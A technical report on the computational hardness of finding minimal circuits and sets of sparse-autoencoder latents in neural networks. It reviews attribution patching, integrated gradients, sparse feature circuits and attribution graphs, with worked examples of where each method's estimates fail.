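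The paper's theorems don't rule out an approximation factor that is a larger multiple of $\ln n$. Greedy search achieves a logarithmic factor for set cover, but the paper gives no algorithm with such a guarantee for circuits in general.

For sufficient circuits, the paper rules out approximation schemes but not fixed-factor approximations, such as an efficient algorithm that always finds a circuit at most twice the smallest size. The proof also seems to need an unstated assumption that every neuron in the circuit keeps some of its inputs. Without this assumption, a much smaller circuit also gives the right output.

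A more direct construction avoids the difficulty and proves more. Take a set-cover problem with $n$ elements, and build a network with one output neuron per element. For each set, add a chain of $L$ hidden neurons that carries a 1 from the input neuron to the outputs for that set's elements. The full network outputs 1 everywhere, and a circuit does the same exactly when its complete chains cover every element. If the smallest cover has $s$ sets, the smallest sufficient circuit has

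$$1 + n + L s$$

neurons. When $L$ is much larger than $n$, the size of the circuit is almost proportional to the number of sets. The limits for set cover therefore apply here too, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a sufficient circuit within any fixed factor of the smallest unless P = NP.

### What stays easy, and what is open

A program can quickly find the neurons that respond to a concept, which Adolfi and colleagues call *gnostic neurons*. A neuron qualifies if its activation reaches a given threshold on every sample input that contains the concept and on no sample input that lacks it. The program can test each neuron separately, much as TopK compares separate scores. The problem stays easy if we also require that silencing each neuron alone changes some behaviour, but it would become hard if we asked for the smallest *group* with such an effect.

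*Quasi-minimal* circuits are also easy to find for a single input. Such a circuit reproduces the output and contains one known neuron, the breaking point, whose removal changes that output. In a network of $n$ neurons, binary search finds such a circuit after about $\log n$ runs. Ramaswamy calculated that about 40 experiments would be enough for a brain with a hundred billion neurons. However, only the breaking point is known to matter, so the circuit may contain any number of unnecessary neurons. A similar search works for patching.

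Checking robustness is manageable when the set $H$ is small. With 20 neurons in $H$, there are about a million subsets to remove, and each takes one run to test. For the global version, the paper gives a method that works when the network also has few inputs, but it leaves open whether a small $H$ is enough by itself. A small $H$ is not enough unless P = NP, as the network with the logical formula shows. When $H$ contains only the last neuron before the output, deciding whether its removal ever matters means deciding whether the formula can be satisfied.

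The most important question the paper lists as open is whether a fast algorithm can find a minimal circuit of any size, even for a single input. The hardness proofs all depend on a size limit. Without one, we need only a circuit from which nothing can be removed, and the museum network shows that finding such a circuit is sometimes easy. The paper also leaves open how well fast algorithms can approximate the smallest circuits that meet its minimality condition, and whether quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find for all inputs.

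### Why a circuit passes its tests and then fails

Researchers sometimes find a circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour on a dataset but behaves differently on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues argue that their theorems partly explain these "interpretability illusions". Finding local circuits is in an easier complexity class than finding global ones, and finding quasi-minimal circuits is easier still. The usual tools run in polynomial time, so they are likely to find the easier kinds, which may look faithful and minimal without being so in general.

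The smallest circuit that preserves a network's output on one input can fail on other inputs, even when finding it is computationally easy. Suppose a network labels emails as spam, and its output neuron has a positive bias. If we remove every hidden neuron, the remaining circuit labels every email as spam. This circuit is sufficient for any single spam email, and no smaller one exists. An algorithm that perfectly solved the problem for one spam email would therefore return a circuit that mislabels ordinary mail. This could happen even if P = NP, because the problem only requires the circuit to preserve the output for that one email. Minimizing the circuit's size makes this worse, since it favors removing neurons that matter only for other inputs.

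Searching for global circuits instead might avoid the problem, but that search is in a harder complexity class if NP ≠ coNP, and even checking one candidate is coNP-complete in general. Researchers therefore can't expect a general, efficient method that finds the smallest circuit and guarantees that it matches the network on every input.

Most researchers don't need a circuit that matches the network on every possible input. Suppose we fix a circuit, then compare it with the network on 1,000 new emails drawn at random. If they agree on all of them, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of emails from the same source. This test takes little computation, no matter how hard it is to check every possible input. But the bound doesn't apply to emails from a different source, and many of the reported illusions involve this kind of change.

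A tool introduced by Conmy and colleagues in 2023 removes components one at a time, as long as the network's behaviour changes little. It runs in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time tool can find the smallest circuit in every network, but the theorems don't predict how often this one will fail on trained networks.

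## What the proofs say about sparse autoencoder latents

The circuit theorems treat neurons as a circuit's parts, but many researchers now select among latents instead. People often call it intractable to link latents to a model's outputs, but they may be referring to quite different limits.

Some mean that the explanation would be too long. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* suggests that it "may be intractable" to describe a model a terabyte in size briefly enough for people to understand. A faster computer wouldn't remove this limit, so it is separate from NP-hardness. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a version of it for completely faithful explanations, from which anyone could compute the model's output probabilities for any prompt. If such an explanation has length $L$, then on average, and up to small terms,

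$$L + \log(\text{perplexity}) \ \ge\ \text{complexity of the correct outputs}.$$

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the correct outputs. The complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the prompt. The inequality holds because the explanation can be part of such a program. A model that predicts complex outputs well therefore has no short explanation of this kind. A list of the latents behind one answer can still be short, because it doesn't specify everything the model does.

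Other papers are concerned with the compute needed in practice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that each intervention typically requires a run of the model, so testing every latent can be "prohibitively expensive". Adolfi and colleagues use "intractable" in its formal, complexity-theoretic sense, but their theorems are about neurons, not sparse autoencoder latents.

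### Four tasks

Suppose an autoencoder reads one layer of a model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) splits the activation into

$$h = b + e + \sum_i z_i d_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its dictionary column, $b$ is an offset and $e$ is the reconstruction error. To test a set of latents, we keep $b$, $e$ and the latents in the set, replace the other latents with zero, and run the later layers on the result. The set is *sufficient* if the output stays the same. "Linking latents to outputs" could then refer to any of these tasks:

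| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Measure one latent's effect on a given input | One extra run |
| Measure the effect of a given set on a given input | One extra run |
| Find the smallest sufficient set for a given input | NP-complete |
| Prove that ablating a latent never changes the output, on any input | coNP-complete |

The last two entries describe the worst case and follow from the derivations below.

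Measuring effects one latent at a time is slow but tractable. Ablating an inactive latent changes nothing, so only the active ones need a run. With 50 active latents per token, a 100-token prompt takes 5,000 runs for one layer, and the number grows in proportion to the prompt's length. Gradient-based estimates take much less compute, and Sarkar and Deka (2026) used them in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* on dictionaries with up to 1,048,576 latents for Gemma-2-2B.

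Keeping or dropping the error $e$ changes what these measurements mean. If $e$ is kept and contains most of what the later layers use, even the empty set of latents may be sufficient, so sufficiency tells us little about the latents. Dropping $e$ avoids this problem but changes the model. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their autoencoder with 16 million latents, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation.

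Finding the smallest sufficient set is a different kind of task, because $n$ active latents have $2^n$ subsets. That number alone doesn't make the problem hard, so we need a reduction to prove hardness. We derived the two hardness arguments below for this report, and they are not published theorems.

### Making every latent a neuron

The simplest way to transfer the neuron theorems is to choose an autoencoder that changes nothing. Take a layer whose activations are never negative, such as the output of a ReLU, and let the encoder and decoder both be the identity matrix, with no offsets. The code is then

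$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(h) = h ,$$

so each latent equals one neuron and there is no reconstruction error. Ablating a latent has the same effect as removing its neuron. A fast method for finding the smallest sufficient set of latents, for any network and dictionary, would have to work for this dictionary too.

The neuron theorems need two adjustments before they apply to latents. Adolfi and colleagues count the input and output neurons as part of every circuit, so we subtract these from the size limit because they have no latents. Their circuits also draw on all the hidden layers, while an autoencoder usually covers one. We could give every hidden layer its own identity autoencoder, so that the latents are exactly the hidden neurons.

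The proof also works with a single autoencoder. In the clique network from the previous section, each person has a neuron, each pair of acquaintances has a neuron, and the output is 1 if at least $\tfrac{k(k-1)}{2}$ pair neurons are active. We apply the identity autoencoder only to the person neurons and leave the pair neurons and the output neuron intact. If there are fewer than $\tfrac{k(k-1)}{2}$ pairs of acquaintances, no $k$ people can all know each other. Otherwise, the full network outputs 1. A set of $k$ latents preserves this output only if it activates $\tfrac{k(k-1)}{2}$ pair neurons, which means that all $k$ people know each other.

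The smallest-set problem is therefore NP-hard even for latents in one layer. It is also in NP, and so NP-complete, because one run is enough to check a proposed set. The construction also carries over the result about small circuits, so if FPT ≠ W[1], the problem isn't fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the set we are looking for.

Real autoencoders have more latents than dimensions, and many take activations with negative entries as input. We can handle negative entries with a dictionary made of the identity matrix and its negative, which gives each entry one latent for its positive part and another for its negative part. We can also add any number of latents that stay inactive on the chosen input, so the proof still works however small the fraction of active latents is.

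Sparsity does shrink the search, because only the active latents are candidates. For one token with 20 active latents, a program can try every set in about a million runs. With 50 active latents, trying every set of up to five takes about 2.4 million runs. But the 5,000 active latents of a 100-token prompt form about $2.6 \times 10^{16}$ sets of five. The hardness result is about growth in the number of active latents, so it has little bearing on a search within one token at one layer.

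In the previous section's network for a logical formula, the last neuron before the output activates only when the inputs satisfy the formula. The identity dictionary makes this neuron a latent, so deciding whether ablating it changes the output for at least one input is just as hard as before, although testing a given input takes only one extra run.

### An AND of ORs

In the clique network, latents matter in combination because an active pair needs both people. The opposite arrangement, in which latents can stand in for one another, is just as hard. Suppose the active latents all have the value 1, and the later layers combine them in groups called *clauses*. A clause is satisfied if at least one of its latents is present (an OR), and the output is on if every clause is satisfied (an AND). One layer of ReLU neurons and an output score are enough to compute this:

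$$y = \tfrac12 - \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in C_j} z_i\Big).$$

The ReLU term for clause $C_j$ is 0 if any of its latents remains and 1 if none does. The output is on when $y$ is positive, so a single unsatisfied clause turns it off.

A set of latents is sufficient exactly when it is a *hitting set*, meaning it contains at least one latent from every clause. Finding the smallest hitting set is equivalent to set cover, with each latent covering the clauses that contain it. When every clause has two latents, this is the museum guard problem, with latents as junctions and clauses as corridors.

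Suppose there are four latents and the clauses are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. With all four latents present, every clause is satisfied and $y = \tfrac12$. Removing any one latent doesn't change the output, because the other latent in each of its clauses is still there. Someone who ablated the latents one by one would measure no effect each time, and might conclude that none of them matters. But removing 1 and 2 together leaves the first clause unsatisfied and turns the output off.

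No single latent is sufficient, since latent 2 misses {3, 4}, latent 3 misses {1, 2}, and the others miss two clauses each. Of the six possible pairs, three work:

- {1, 3}
- {2, 3}
- {2, 4}

The smallest sufficient sets therefore have two members each, and there are three of them. Two of these, {1, 3} and {2, 4}, share no latents. If the latents had readable labels, these two sets could suggest entirely different explanations of the same output, and a researcher could not use size or faithfulness to choose between them.

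The latents' importance is harder to detect when clauses are larger. If every clause has ten latents, removing any nine changes nothing, so even a program that tested every set of up to nine latents would measure no effect.

The reduction from set cover preserves solution size exactly, so the limits on approximating set cover also apply here. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a sufficient set of latents whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest.

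Exchanging the ANDs and ORs makes a different question hard. Suppose the output is on if latents 1 and 2 are both present, or 2 and 3, or 3 and 4. Any one of these pairs is a smallest sufficient set, and finding one is easy if we can read the pairs from the weights. Finding the fewest latents whose removal turns the output off is now the hard problem, because they must include at least one latent from every pair. The answers are again {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}.

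### When sorting is enough

In other networks the smallest set is easy to find. Suppose each latent $i$ adds $c_i$ to the output regardless of which other latents are present, and we want the smallest set whose total is at least a given threshold. We sort the contributions and take the largest ones until the total reaches the threshold. If the $k$ largest fall short, every other set of $k$ does too, so no smaller set would work.

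For example, suppose the contributions are 5, 3, 2, 1, −1 and −4, which add up to 6, and the threshold is also 6. The largest contribution is not enough, but the two largest add up to 8, so the answer is two latents.

This situation can arise near the end of a language model, where the last step multiplies the activation by a matrix to give each possible next token a score, or *logit*. If the autoencoder is applied to the final activation, the effect of latent $i$ on the gap between two tokens' logits is $z_i$ times a fixed number, apart from a final normalisation. In models such as Gemma, the normalisation multiplies the whole gap by a positive number, which doesn't change which token has the higher logit. Sorting the latents by their effect on the gap therefore finds the fewest that keep the logit for "Paris" above the logit for "Rome".

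For a latent earlier in the model, the same calculation gives only its *direct* effect and misses effects that pass through later layers, such as the ANDs and ORs above. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls this technique direct logit attribution and notes this limitation.

Even with a purely additive output, small changes to the requirement can make the problem hard again. For example, we may want "Paris" to remain the model's top token. Suppose "Paris" always has a logit of 0, and each rival token has a logit of $\tfrac12$ minus the number of latents remaining from one clause. Then "Paris" stays on top exactly when the set includes a latent from every clause. Keeping it there is therefore as hard as finding a hitting set, even with a single prompt and no non-linear layer.

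Requiring one set of latents to work on many prompts has the same effect. Suppose each latent adds 1 to the output on the prompts where it is active, and the output must exceed $\tfrac12$ on every prompt. For any single prompt, one active latent is enough. A set that works for all the prompts must include at least one latent that is active on each prompt, so choosing the set is a set cover problem with prompts as the elements.

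The set-cover example from the first section shows how this makes sorting fail. Let latent A be active on prompts 1, 2 and 3, latent B on prompts 4, 5 and 6, and latent C on prompts 1, 2, 4 and 5. The smallest set that covers all six prompts is A and B. But C has the highest average contribution, so sorting by average picks C first and then A or B. With C and A, the output is off on prompt 6, even though the average output is higher than with A and B. Sorting would give the right answer if we cared only about the average, so the difficulty comes from requiring the output to be on for every prompt.

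Matching the output exactly is also hard. In the example with six contributions, the two largest add up to 8, which is more than the original total of 6, while 5 and 1 match it. The general problem is at least as hard as *subset sum*, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of positive whole numbers add up to a target $t$. Suppose each number is the contribution of a latent, and another latent has a negative contribution that brings the total down to $t$. A smaller set can then match the total only if it omits the negative latent and its numbers add up to $t$. This hardness matters less in practice because it depends on very large or very precise numbers. If we round each contribution to, say, a thousandth of the total, a program can tabulate the possible sums and usually finishes quickly.

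### Guarantees for a neighbourhood of inputs

Ladner and Althoff (2026) study latents directly in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They ask whether an autoencoder's description of an activation stays accurate, and whether its most active latents stay the same, when the input changes slightly. They don't look for the latents behind an output or prove that any search is hard.

For each test sentence they choose a target word and paraphrase the words before it. They record the activation at the target word for every paraphrase, then note the lowest and highest value of each entry. These ranges define a box $\mathcal{H}$ in activation space. An autoencoder is *$\delta$-equivalent* to the model on this box if

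$$\|h - \hat h\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H},$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and the norm is the largest error in any single entry. For a transcoder, the definition compares its output with that of the MLP block it imitates.

A box contains infinitely many activations, so testing them one by one is impossible, and verifying such properties of neural networks exactly is NP-hard in general. Ladner and Althoff instead compute a *sound* upper bound on the error, which may be higher than the true error but is never lower. Accepting an inexact bound lets the method run in polynomial time.

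The calculation starts with the latents' scores before the activation function. If a latent has the encoder row $w$ and offset $a$, and the box extends $\epsilon$ in each direction from $h$, its score lies between

$$w\cdot h + a - \epsilon\|w\|_1 \quad\text{and}\quad w\cdot h + a + \epsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

These limits are exact. The method then replaces the activation function with a straight line plus an error range. For example, when a score $x$ is between −1 and 1, ReLU lies between $\tfrac12 x$ and $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12$. Once every latent is treated this way, the encoder and decoder combine into a single matrix, and routine arithmetic is enough to bound the error.

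For $m$ dimensions and $n$ latents, Ladner and Althoff prove that the bound is sound and that computing it takes time proportional to $m^2 n$. Handling all the latents explicitly would take time proportional to $m n^2$, which is 32 times as much for the GPT-2 autoencoder with 768 dimensions and 24,576 latents. The proof relies on the soundness of an existing verifier, and they checked their added steps in the proof language Lean.

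The score ranges also show which latents must stay among the $K$ most active. A latent is safe if fewer than $K$ others have an upper limit that reaches its lower limit. If $s$ of the original top $K$ are safe, then the overlap between the original top $K$ and the top $K$ anywhere in the box, measured as shared latents divided by all latents in either list, is at least

$$\frac{s}{2K - s}.$$

This test can miss stable latents because it treats the scores as if they could vary independently. Suppose $K = 1$ and two latents have scores $x$ and $x - 0.1$, with $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1. The first latent always scores higher, but the test doesn't certify it because the two ranges overlap.

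TopK autoencoders are harder to analyze because whether a latent is active depends on the scores of all the others. The method separates latents that are always or never selected from those that are undecided. To bound each entry of the reconstruction, it sorts the undecided latents' largest possible contributions and adds the top ones, up to the number that could be active at once. Sorting works here, as in the additive case, because each entry of the reconstruction is a sum.

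Their experiments cover GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They searched each box for the activation that most changed the set of the 20 most active latents. When one word was replaced with a synonym, the overlap averaged 0.37 over the layers for GPT-2's autoencoders and 0.78 for Gemma 2's. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, the averages fell to 0.13 and 0.54. An overlap of 0.13 means only about 5 of the 20 latents remained.

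These figures probably overstate how fragile the latents are to actual rewording. A box includes activations that mix entries from different paraphrases, and there may be no sentence that produces them. In the opening example, about growing a biological culture, the permitted change is from "someone" to "somebody". An optimiser found a point inside the resulting box where the biological latents disappear, but this doesn't show that the new wording itself removes them. Some changes in the latents may also be appropriate, since GPT-2's own next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

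The certified results are more secure, but they are weak for ordinary autoencoders, especially in later layers. In GPT-2's layer 1, the autoencoder's typical error was provably below 1 per entry, about as much as the paraphrases changed the activation. Both the bounds and the errors that the search found grew with depth, so loose bounds can't fully explain the weaker results in later layers.

Ladner and Althoff trained the autoencoder to keep the certified error small over the whole box, which reduced that error at layer 6 by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder also used an average of only 13.9 latents per activation, down from 74.4, but its ordinary reconstruction was somewhat worse. The method could still guarantee only two or three of the top 20 latents.

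Dictionary size did not prevent the method from producing bounds for a Llama autoencoder with 131,072 latents, but almost all of the latents were undecided when the paraphrases were extensive. With those paraphrases, the median certified error at layer 1 was about 1.9, while the largest errors found by the search had a median of about 0.19. The true worst case is somewhere between the two.

Each of these certificates covers a box of activations at one layer, built from sampled paraphrases, and none extends to the model's output. Certifying the whole model would require each block's output range to fit inside the box for the next block, but the boxes are still too small, by a factor of about five at GPT-2's layer 6. Even a complete chain of certificates would show only that the latents describe the activations accurately. Showing which latents cause an output would require a further proof.

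### What is not established

Researchers rarely need a set of latents to reproduce an output exactly, so it matters whether finding an approximate match is easier. Adolfi and colleagues leave this question for future work. Allowing a tolerance doesn't always help on a single input. If we change the AND-of-ORs network so that it outputs exactly 1 when every clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise, the chosen latents must still form a hitting set for any tolerance below 1.

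Over many prompts, a set of latents can be easier to find if we let it fail on some prompts and also accept a larger set. Suppose $k$ latents are enough to keep the output on for every prompt in the additive example. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to find $k$ sets that cover more than about 63% of the elements, even when some $k$ sets cover them all, so finding $k$ latents that work on 95% of the prompts is also hard. But if we can use $3k$ latents, we can always reach 95% with the greedy method, which repeatedly adds the latent that turns the output on for the most remaining prompts.

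The guarantee for the greedy algorithm depends on latents becoming less useful as others join the set. The clique network lacks this property, because a person's latent does nothing until an acquaintance's is present. The derivations therefore don't show how much a realistic tolerance helps when some latents make each other less useful and others make each other more useful, as may happen in a language model.

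There is also no proof that the problem is hard for dictionaries learned from data. Both derivations use a dictionary chosen for convenience and put the difficulty into the later layers, whose weights we chose freely. Learning a different dictionary wouldn't necessarily remove that difficulty, but it would change which latents are active and how they overlap. To prove hardness for learned dictionaries, we would have to show that training on some kind of data can produce latents and later layers that encode hard problems.

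The same gap exists for trained transformers. Adolfi and colleagues point out that transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so their results bear on the search for circuits of neurons in transformers. One could probably build a transformer that contains a hard example by making its attention layers output zero, though the skip connections and normalisation would need care. That would show that some transformers are hard to analyse, but not that training produces them. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes good circuits easy to find, but they think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

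## Ranking latents by their estimated effect

Most interpretability tools give each latent a score that estimates how much the output depends on it, then keep the highest-scoring latents instead of searching over sets. If each latent contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others, this finds the smallest set, as the additive case showed. Otherwise it is a heuristic, and it can fail because a score misjudges one latent's effect or because the effects don't add up even though every score is right.

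### One gradient for every latent

Let $m$ be the quantity to explain, such as the logit for "is" minus the logit for "are". The natural score for latent $i$ is the drop in $m$ when we set its value $z_i$ to zero. Measuring this for every active latent takes one run of the model per latent, or 5,000 runs for the 100-token prompt in the previous section.

*Attribution patching*, a method that Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the drops together. It treats $m$ as a straight line in each latent's value, with the slope that $m$ has at the current activation:

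$$m(z) - m(z \text{ with } z_i = 0) \;\approx\; z_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}.$$

Latent $i$ adds $z_i d_i$ to the activation $h$, so the chain rule gives the slope as

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i} = \nabla_h m \cdot d_i .$$

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, produces $\nabla_h m$ for every layer and token in one backward pass. After that, each latent requires only a dot product. Researchers often replace a latent's value with its value $z_i'$ on a second prompt instead of with zero. The estimated change in $m$ is then $(z_i' - z_i)$ times the slope. *Sparse Feature Circuits* notes that this takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, however many latents there are. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is about four forward passes' worth.

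The estimate is exact if $m$ is linear between the two values. Suppose instead that $m = \min(1, z)$ for a single latent with $z = 2$. Removing the latent lowers $m$ from 1 to 0. But $m$ is constant above $z = 1$, so the slope at $z = 2$ is zero and so is the score.

### Better estimates of single effects

*Integrated gradients* deals with the ceiling by measuring the slope at several points on the way from zero to the current value and taking the average:

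$$\text{score}_i = z_i \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{\,(j/N)\,z}$$

With $N = 10$ in the example above, we measure the slope at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8. Half of these points lie below the ceiling, where the slope is 1, so the average is 0.5 and the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is correct. This takes about ten times as many passes. Treating each layer separately takes even more, since scaling down the latents in one layer changes the inputs to the next.

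Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how far attribution patching is from exact patching and tried a different correction. If a patch changes an activation by $\delta$, the next term in the Taylor expansion of its effect is

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$. A second backward pass gives $H\delta$ without ever writing out $H$. For large patches, they split $\delta$ into several steps and correct each one.

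The correction must account for the whole network after the patched component. Earlier fixes used only the curvature of the component's own activation function. Across three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. In one test, correcting with the local curvature gave an error above 750%, much larger than the error with no correction.

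Most of their results concern attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. In the name task below, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five components with the largest true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
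|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

One corrected step made the estimates for Pythia-410M much worse, because the patch was too large for a single Taylor expansion. On the factual task, even the best methods had errors of about 40%.

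Errors of this size can change which parts are selected. One head in GPT-2 has the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. The correction moves it up to 12th. For a circuit of 20 heads, attribution patching still identified 19 correctly, and the corrected scores identified all 20.

Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the components whose second-order term is large relative to the first-order estimate. On GPT-2's name task, this gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. However, the correction needs its own backward passes for every head, while an exact patch needs one forward pass per head. For a short list of suspicious heads, measuring the effect directly seems to take no more compute than correcting the estimate.

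### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues applied these estimates to latents. For every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, they trained separate autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. Each dictionary had 64 times as many columns as its activation had dimensions.

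With each activation split into latents and an error $e$, as in the previous section, backpropagation yields a gradient for every latent. Marks and colleagues also scored the error at each place in the model. These errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance of the activations. Attribution patching was accurate for most latents and errors but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients with ten steps. They kept every latent and error whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold, then scored the connections between them in a similar way.

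The test task was subject-verb agreement, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". They measured the *faithfulness* of a circuit $C$ as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the average score when everything outside the circuit has its mean value, $m(M)$ is the full model's score, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the score when every part has its mean value. A value of 1 means that the circuit scores as well as the full model. They applied the test only from layer 2 on, since earlier parts often respond to particular words that don't appear in the test sentences.

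Fewer than 100 parts accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the comparison is biased towards the latents, because a single error term counts as one part and can carry everything an autoencoder missed at that point in the network. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream error terms, performance collapsed, and even large circuits couldn't restore it. Removing only the attention and MLP error terms reduced performance less.

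*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that neurons can give sparse circuits too. Its "neurons" are coordinates of the same activations, which needn't come directly from a non-linearity. The paper scores them with RelP, which changes the rules of backpropagation at certain operations to get better estimates of their effects.

To look more closely, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the circuit for sentences with a relative clause had only 86 parts. People could follow this circuit. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause, and a third group promotes the matching verb form. The circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

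The selected latents were still useful for editing a model. In one experiment, a classifier was trained to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses women. Its circuit had 67 latents, and a person judged 55 of them to be irrelevant to the profession. Ablating those 55 raised the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%, and lowered its accuracy at predicting gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Ablating the 55 neurons that most affected gender prediction, chosen using the balanced data, raised profession accuracy to only 75.5%.

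### Attribution graphs

A gradient through many layers combines every route from a latent to the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) separated these routes with a *replacement model*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on an 18-layer language model. Each of the transcoder's latents reads the input of one MLP layer and helps predict the outputs of that layer and all later MLP layers. In the replacement model, these predictions take the place of the MLP layers, which contain most of the original model's non-linear steps.

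The replacement is imperfect. According to the summary in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, the largest transcoder led to the same top token as the original model on about half of the prompts. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing part of each MLP output back as a fixed error. They also freeze the normalisation denominators at their values on that prompt, along with the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others.

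With all of this fixed, information travels from one latent to the next only through additions and multiplications by constants. If the active latents $s$ have values $a_s$, the score of a later latent $t$ before its activation function is

$$b_t + \sum_s a_s\, w_{st},$$

where $b_t$ is constant and $w_{st}$ combines what $s$ writes with what $t$ reads. The sum also has terms for the input tokens and the errors. Each term $a_s w_{st}$ becomes an edge in an *attribution graph*, which ends at the logits of the likely next tokens. There is no approximation in these numbers so long as everything frozen stays frozen.

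A graph for one prompt can have thousands of nodes, so the next step is to rank them by their *influence* on the output. Suppose the output receives 3 from latent P and −1 from latent Q. Ignoring signs, P supplies 75% of the total and Q 25%. If P in turn gets half of its own input from Q, then Q's influence is

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625 .$$

In general, let $A$ be the table of these shares. The influence through paths of every length is

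$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

and the sum ends because no path can return to an earlier layer. The program sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they hold 80% of the total, then does the same for edges with a limit of 98%. Ameisen and colleagues report that this typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses only 20% of the explained behaviour.

The 80% figure measures influence within the graph, so the remaining latents might not reproduce 80% of the original model's output if we ablated the others. Error nodes also have influence, but the graph doesn't show where they come from. Researchers check a graph by changing some of its latents in the original model and seeing whether the output responds as predicted. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* supports these interventions.

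According to Knowledge Atlas, even with these tools, only about 25% of prompts gave satisfying insight. One reason is that the attention patterns are frozen, so the graphs show which information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to one token rather than another. A later paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, added a way to break down the attention computation.

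Other groups have repeated the work on open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, describes the resulting graphs as generally sensible, with both expected and unexpected mechanisms, but with "some uninterpretable components and missing pieces". In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire also found interesting structure, but saw hints that different sparse models may break down the same mechanism differently.

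### Latents that act together

All of these methods give each latent one number, which may not be enough, as two small functions show. Take two latents, each with the value 1. The function $\min(1, z_1 + z_2)$ acts as an OR, since either latent alone keeps the output at 1. The function $\max(0, z_1 + z_2 - 1)$ acts as an AND, since the output is 1 only if both are present.

| | OR: $\min(1, z_1 + z_2)$ | AND: $\max(0, z_1 + z_2 - 1)$ |
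|---|---|---|
| Drop from removing one latent | 0 | 1 |
| Attribution patching, each latent | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, each latent | ½ | ½ |
| Drop from removing both | 1 | 1 |

For the OR, both ablation scores are zero, although removing the two latents together removes the whole output. The hitting-set example fails in the same way. For the AND, each latent's score equals the whole output, so the scores add up to twice the output. Attribution patching gives the same scores as exact ablation in both cases, so better estimates of single effects wouldn't fix either problem.

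Integrated gradients does better on the OR if we scale both latents down together. At a fraction $t$ of their full values, the output is $\min(1, 2t)$, which rises until $t = 1/2$ and then stays flat, and each latent gets half the credit. For the AND, the output is flat in the first half and rises in the second, but each latent still gets half. The scores now add up to the output, but we can no longer use them to distinguish a case where either latent is enough from one where both are needed. If we scale down one latent at a time, as Zhang and Wang do with heads, integrated gradients approximates the exact ablation effect and again gives 0 for the OR.

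Mistakes in the scores then become mistakes in the selection. Suppose the output is

$$\min(1, z_1 + z_2) + 0.4\,z_3$$

and we may keep two latents, all with the value 1. Integrated gradients scores them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so we keep the first two and get an output of 1. Keeping latents 1 and 3 gives 1.4.

Sometimes no ranking can work. Suppose the output is

$$\max(0, z_1 + z_2 - 1) + 0.8\,z_3 .$$

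If we can keep only one latent, the best choice is latent 3, which gives 0.8. If we can keep two, the best choice is latents 1 and 2, which together give 1, while any pair that includes latent 3 still gives 0.8. No single ranking gives the best choice in both cases, because latent 3 would have to rank first when we keep one latent and below second when we keep two.

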